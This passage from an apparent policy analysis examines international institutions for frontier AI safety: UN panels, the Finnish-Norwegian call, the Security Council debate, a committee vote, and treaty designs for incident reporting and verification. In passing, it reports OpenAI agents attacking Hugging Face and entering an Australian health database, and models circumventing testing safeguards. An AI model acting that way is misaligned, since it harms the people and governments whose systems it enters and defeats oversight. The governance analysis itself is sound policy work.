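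An AI company could bargain in the same way if several safety institutes could each certify a model for the same market, because it would choose the most lenient one. It couldn't do this if only one body had the right to inspect. Duplication should therefore be most harmful in evaluation and certification. Having several bodies receive incident reports would waste some effort, but they wouldn't compete to be lenient unless companies could choose where to report.

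Studies that compare many fields are also hard to interpret because governments create the most institutions where problems are hardest. Pratt's data include 16 organisations working on counterterrorism, a field that expanded rapidly after the attacks of September 2001. Finding more terrorism where more organisations were active wouldn't show that the organisations had caused it. This bias makes overlap look worse than it is, while selection into treaties often makes treaties look better than they are, so the two errors can't be expected to cancel out.

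### The living, the dead and the zombies

A new institution can also fail by losing its purpose without closing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and sorted them by how active they were. About 52 per cent were alive and functioning, about 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were what she calls zombies, which still exist but do little. She also notes that some organisations abandon their original purpose and survive on a new one, which doesn't fit any of the three categories.

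Organisations with similar goals and members compete for staff. Gray found that the active ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented people and make policy with some independence. Again, the cause could run the other way, because good people prefer to work for organisations that are already doing well. But if Gray is right that talented staff help keep an organisation active, an AI body that can't match AI companies' salaries is more likely to become a zombie.

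Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that of 561 intergovernmental organisations created after 1815, 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed. She used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an organisation will close at a given age and can include those that still exist. Outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of closure. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most vulnerable. Some organisations hand their work to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations, so closure isn't always failure.

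Hoffman's synthesis suggests that a treaty among a handful of countries is more likely to work, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data suggest that a small organisation is less likely to last. A treaty between the United States and China would have the smallest possible membership and would end if either country left, whereas a larger organisation can survive a departure. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals speed up an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant state can instead prompt reforms or the return of members.

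### Why AI may not follow the averages

Nobody has measured the benefits of specialisation and the drawbacks of overlap on the same scale, so these studies can't confirm or refute the fourth premise. But they make it harder to assume that a new treaty will bring any benefits. An advocate of one should be able to say what happens to a party that breaks the rules, and why a developer couldn't get the same approval from a more lenient body.

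It is also unclear which past treaties are the right comparison. An AI treaty could count as a security treaty, and security treaties show no significant average effect. If it restricted trade with non-members, it would partly resemble a trade treaty, but trade treaties may work for reasons that don't apply to AI. Exporters gain from open markets and complain when another country breaks the rules, whereas few companies would gain as directly from a foreign rival's safety tests.

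Averages across countries are also a poor guide when the United States and China matter so much more than the rest. In a typical study, a treaty that changed the behaviour of 100 small states but had no effect on those two would look successful, while one that restrained only those two might barely change the average.

The largest risks are also rare, if they happen at all. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for twenty years would rise from 67 per cent to 82 per cent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the treaty had worked, even though halving the risk would be very valuable. Researchers would have to study something more frequent, such as reported incidents. But a successful reporting duty would increase the number of known incidents in its first years,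 so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily make the treaty look harmful.

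## The proposals for a frontier AI institution at the United Nations

In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments' proposals that autumn ranged from a trial of incident reporting to a framework convention. Any resulting institution would work alongside two bodies the UN had set up a year earlier.

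### The Panel and the Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and set out their mandates in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they write a report that draws on existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can explain that safety tests miss certain dangers but can't recommend a particular law in response.

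The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss AI. Its two chairs write a non-binding summary, though some governments had wanted more. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that one early draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance and a later one for a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the chairs of the 2027 meeting will hold consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the UN's digital policy.

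Neither body has the power to question a company, test a model or read an incident log, and neither may address military AI. They have no budget of their own and rely on donations and existing UN resources, at a time when the UN is short of cash. During the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue them.

The Assembly created both bodies without a vote. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

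The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that July. Its members warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they also warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and events soon supported these warnings when OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. The Panel described the attack in a brief in September, after OpenAI and METR had already published their accounts.

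### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It carried 22 names, which represented 20 states and the European Commission. About half of the states were European members of the EU or its close neighbours, and the others included Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories made three requests:

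1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

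The statement is more cautious than some of its press coverage. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding international oversight, but the signatories only want states to explore an institution. The institution's strongest power would be to call a meeting, so it couldn't halt a training run as states could under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. That may be a sensible place to start, since governments give up little by agreeing to meet. But somebody still has to discover that a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer testing an internal prototype may be the only one who knows.

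The first request also omits rules on how to contain a model during a test, although the signatories mention systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

The follow-up focused on the second request. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the leaders had met online and discussed incident reporting. He suggested that interested countries start with a pilot programme to test secure ways of sharing information, and he wanted it to include near misses, as in aviation. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries had signed the call, but the United States and China had not.

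Near misses are the right target, because a system limited to actual harm would have left out OpenAI's warnings in May and June. People don't like to report their own mistakes, a problem that the pilot programme would face and that aviation has also had to solve. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes the pilots' names. The regulator then usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI company would probably want a similar promise before it reported a failed containment test, and campaigners would probably object.

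The case that the first section described as a future possibility, with the developer in one country and the victim in another, had also occurred. On 23 September, two days after signing the call, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

### A convention, a Council meeting and a pledge

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further on 26 September, telling the General Assembly that states should explore "all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late for a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework.

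Balakrishnan named the ITU and the IAEA as examples of what a new institution might do. The ITU mostly coordinates technical standards that its members want to share anyway, while the IAEA sends inspectors to check states that others don't entirely trust. A convention modelled on the ITU would be much easier to agree on, but Balakrishnan's main worries include loss of control and biological weapons, and shared standards won't deal with a developer that hides its results.

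The UN Security Council had discussed the same risks three days before. France held the presidency and argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four invited speakers proposed:

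| Speaker | Incident reporting | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel | A common definition and a shared mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for warnings | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI for biological weapons; verification; common tests |
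| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | More open-source tools |

All four wanted incident reporting, but not all of the same kind. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July incident, asked for the complete record of what the agents did. Altman's proposal, as Xinhua reports it, would leave more to the judgment of whoever classifies the incident. A complete record would be far more useful to an investigator, but attackers could learn from a published one how the agents got in, so an institution would have to limit who could read it.

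Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is narrow enough that every government could sign it, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. A new agreement would add something only if it specified what governments must require of AI companies, such as which models to test for this danger and what happens to a model that fails.

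On 9 November, six states and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

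This is soft law, like the Seoul pledges of 2024, and has most of the same weaknesses. The promise of early warnings is an improvement because it covers what happens inside a company before outsiders notice. But a company that does not think an alarm signals danger, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026, can keep quiet without feeling that it has broken its promise.

### What the United States, China and the developing countries want

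The United States objects to global rules on AI in general. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February, the US delegate had told the General Assembly that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

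The argument for this is reasonable. The UN has few people who understand frontier models, and most of its members have no leading developer and would lose little from a mistaken rule. American courts and agencies can already compel OpenAI to hand over records, which no UN body can do. But Australia would find the argument more convincing if American law guaranteed that foreign governments would be told promptly about an American company's agents in their databases.

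China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. At the same meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and said the opposing position served an attempt by "certain major powers" to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In July 2025, China had also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Countries that are behind often find it easier to favour restraint. China's support for UN rules doesn't mean it has agreed to let inspectors into its laboratories, though the United States hasn't tested the offer.

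On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This brings together the two states that any frontier treaty needs, and it didn't require a conference of all 193 UN members. The drawback for other countries is that neither government has promised to share what it learns.

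Most developing countries give priority instead to building their own AI capacity. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) notes that, in the more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to put countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) concludes that access to the technology was the one recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments. The chairs' summary also lists unequal access to computing power, data and skills as one of four points of convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global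 Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Whether this demand conflicts with safety depends on what people want access to. Training, computing power and AI services for hospitals or schools pose little frontier risk, and an institution could offer them in return for joining. The IAEA has done something similar since 1957, helping members with medical and agricultural uses of nuclear technology while inspecting their nuclear sites. The weights of the most capable models are riskier to share, because no one can take them back once a state or company has handed them over. To address the concern, the Finnish and Norwegian call includes a promise not to widen the gap in access and an offer of "trusted evaluation" for every region, but many developing countries have asked for much more.

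### The vote of 24 November

The disagreement over access and the UN's role came to a vote in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, whose title mentioned support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It also called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It did not cover military AI.

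The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release lists 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports, while Russian media report 42. On the UN's figures, 43 per cent of participating states supported the draft, including Brazil, China and India.

The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence the UN's separate digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Britain pointed out that the text had no consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

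The EU and the United States both voted against the resolution "supporting" the Panel, but for largely different reasons. The EU had welcomed the Panel and helped to create it, but feared that a majority would rewrite terms that everyone had agreed in 2025. The United States voted no partly because it doesn't want the UN to do this work at all. Some supporters also had doubts, including Mexico, which called for respect for the two bodies' existing mandates. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

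The 79 to 57 vote is not a reliable measure of how many governments support or oppose controlling frontier AI. Many of the governments that had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, including Canada, Australia, Norway and the EU's members, were among the 57. Russia, which voted with the majority, had spent the previous week obstructing talks on autonomous weapons.

The resolution was due to go to the full General Assembly in December. Committee results seldom change there because the same states vote, and a resolution of this kind wouldn't be binding. The damage is more likely to come in 2027, when the chairs of the Dialogue will have to find common understandings among governments that couldn't agree on a text about the Dialogue itself. Those governments had still been able to agree in 2024, when the Assembly adopted one American and one Chinese resolution on civilian AI, both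 without a vote.

### Existing body, protocol or new agency

Governments could give the work to an existing body, write a framework convention and add protocols to it, or create a new agency. They could make different choices for different functions.

| Function | Existing body | Protocol | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Can start now, but states may ignore the result | Can make a standard binding | Useful for tests that involve secrets |
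| Incident reporting | Can receive reports, but can't demand them | Can oblige governments to collect and share them | Could also investigate |
| Verification | Lacks both the legal right and the staff | Can grant the right to inspect | Can supply trained inspectors |
| Limits | Only the Security Council could bind everyone | Binds the states that ratify it | Can judge whether a developer has crossed a limit |

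The case for a treaty is weakest for **standards**. Several organisations already write them, and experts can revise a test every few months if no parliament has to approve the changes. A group of willing states could write its own standards, but it should keep its membership open. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a treaty group's rule wasn't an international standard under trade law because states could join the group only by invitation. A country that bases its testing law on an open group's standard has a better defence against a trade complaint. Some tests can't be public, however. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and the government institutes that hold such tests share them with only a few partners.

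**Incident reporting** needs a legal duty but not a new organisation. The best precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation two days later. States adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. If an accident may affect other countries, the convention obliges a state to tell them what happened, where and when, either directly or through the IAEA, which already existed and could start at once.

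On that timetable, states would have had an AI treaty by December 2026, but they were still discussing a pilot. The comparison is a little unfair, since everybody could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, and the nuclear agency was almost 30 years old. The convention applies to a release that could matter for another country's safety, and the government with the most to hide is the first to judge whether it could. AI negotiators should avoid this weakness. Even so, the convention shows that states, including both superpowers, can quickly agree on a short treaty with one duty after a shock.

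The case for a new agency is strongest for verification. A treaty could give the work to the IAEA, but its inspectors specialize in nuclear material and would need training in AI. A new agency would take years to build, but that work can begin before the treaty enters into force. The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up in 1993, hired and trained inspectors during the four years before the convention took effect.

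A preparatory body can keep operating even if its treaty never takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission in Vienna runs about 300 monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The commission can't send inspectors until the treaty is in force. An AI body in the same position could develop inspection methods and practise them at the laboratories of willing companies, but it would have no right to visit a laboratory without the company's consent.

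**Limits** are the hardest of the four under any design. In principle, the Security Council could impose them on every state at once. In 2004, its resolution 1540 similarly obliged all UN members to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. No state had to ratify anything, and several complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature. A resolution on that model could require every government to make its AI developers report dangerous incidents. But the United States could veto it and, judging by Kratsios' statement, almost certainly would.

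A protocol on limits would bind only the states that joined it, so American and Chinese consent would again be an issue. A framework convention could at least give governments an existing process to use if their views changed after another incident. Critics would reply that it also lets governments appear to be acting in the meantime. Both points are probably true, and a convention with a working reporting duty from the first day would be harder to dismiss than one that left all obligations to later protocols.

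### A clause from the high seas

States will have to define how any new AI institution relates to existing bodies. The newest model is the 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. Article 5 requires parties to interpret and apply the agreement in a way that "does not undermine" relevant treaties and bodies and that promotes coherence with them. Those bodies include regional fisheries organisations, the authority for seabed mining and the UN's shipping agency. The General Assembly had used the same phrase when it authorised the negotiations, which left delegates little choice about including it.

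Suppose scientists find rare corals on an underwater mountain where trawlers fish. The parties to the agreement can declare the area protected, by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. But if a regional fisheries organisation regulates trawling there, the clause allows the parties only to recommend that the organisation stop it. Parties that also belong to the organisation should promote the agreement's aims there, but other members may outvote or block them, so trawling could continue in the protected area.

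The risk comes from the word "undermine", which the agreement doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the new body undermines an existing one only if it makes that body's rules less effective, so a stricter rule would be allowed. On a broad reading, any decision on a subject that the existing body covers would undermine it, even if that body has done nothing for years. The agreement entered into force in January 2026, and its parties have hardly begun to find out which reading will prevail.

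For frontier AI, the broad reading would be very damaging. The ITU, the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and several standards organisations all have some claim to the subject, and a developer's government could point to any of them. If one had adopted a weak voluntary code on testing, the government could argue that a mandatory test undermined the code. Companies would then have a reason to forum-shop in advance by getting weak codes adopted in whichever body was most receptive.

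But negotiators can't leave such a clause out, because the existing bodies have members and secretariats that would oppose a treaty that threatened them. A better version would list the few subjects on which the AI institution decides, such as incident reports and access to records. On those subjects, another body's rule could replace the treaty's only if it was at least as strict. The high seas agreement has a similar test for environmental impact assessments, which a party needn't repeat if an equivalent one exists under another treaty. The AI institution would promise to stay out of everything else, from copyright to medical devices. That promise would reassure the older bodies and keep the new one from slowly spreading into other subjects, which produces so much overlap.

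Someone must still decide whether two rules are equivalent. If the parties decide by consensus, one government can keep a weak rule in place, so this decision needs a majority vote or an independent panel.

### Whether middle powers can use their markets

If the United States stays out, the governments behind the Finnish and Norwegian call could act without it. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, suggested in July that countries needn't wait for all 193 members to agree on a common framework (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She was talking about protecting children, but the same reasoning applies to frontier safety. The EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and their partners could pass similar laws that let a company sell AI services to their citizens only if it reports dangerous incidents and gives qualified evaluators access.

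To be useful, the condition would have to cover conduct abroad, including tests of models the company never intends to sell. Trade law doesn't rule this out. After the United States lost the first round of the dispute over shrimp nets and turtles in 1998, it revised its import ban to accept any foreign programme that protected turtles about as well as its own. Malaysia challenged the revised ban, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. An importing country can therefore set conditions on how foreign producers work, at least for goods, if it applies them flexibly and treats everyone alike. The rules on services are generally looser.

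Whether companies comply depends on what the coalition asks for. A company will comply if leaving the coalition's markets would lose it more revenue than complying everywhere would cost. Reporting incidents costs little, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a reporting system. A company that pauses a training run could lose its lead over its rivals, and no coalition without the United States and China is likely to have a large enough market to make that risk worthwhile. Coalitions could therefore probably use market access to secure reports and some inspections, but not limits on training.

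Companies also have bargaining power. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the EU and blamed uncertain regulation. A government whose hospitals and banks depend on a frontier model for cyber defence would find it hard to ban the supplier, and that dependence grows as the models improve. Models with freely downloadable weights, which many Chinese developers publish, are also hard to regulate. A law can stop companies from selling such a model as a service, but it can't do much about people who download it.

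The American government is a larger obstacle than the companies. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. Washington could respond in the same way to a safety condition, or cite national security to forbid American developers from showing their models to foreign evaluators. Countries would be in a stronger position if they passed their laws together, because a threat against thirty governments is less credible than a threat against one. But most of them depend on the United States for their defence, and it could pressure them one at a time.

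The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris call, has another kind of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Cutting off their supply would hurt every developer within a few years. But the machines contain American components, and the Dutch government has so far restricted their export mainly at American request. A cutoff would be a desperate measure, and none of the 2026 proposals suggested anything close to it.
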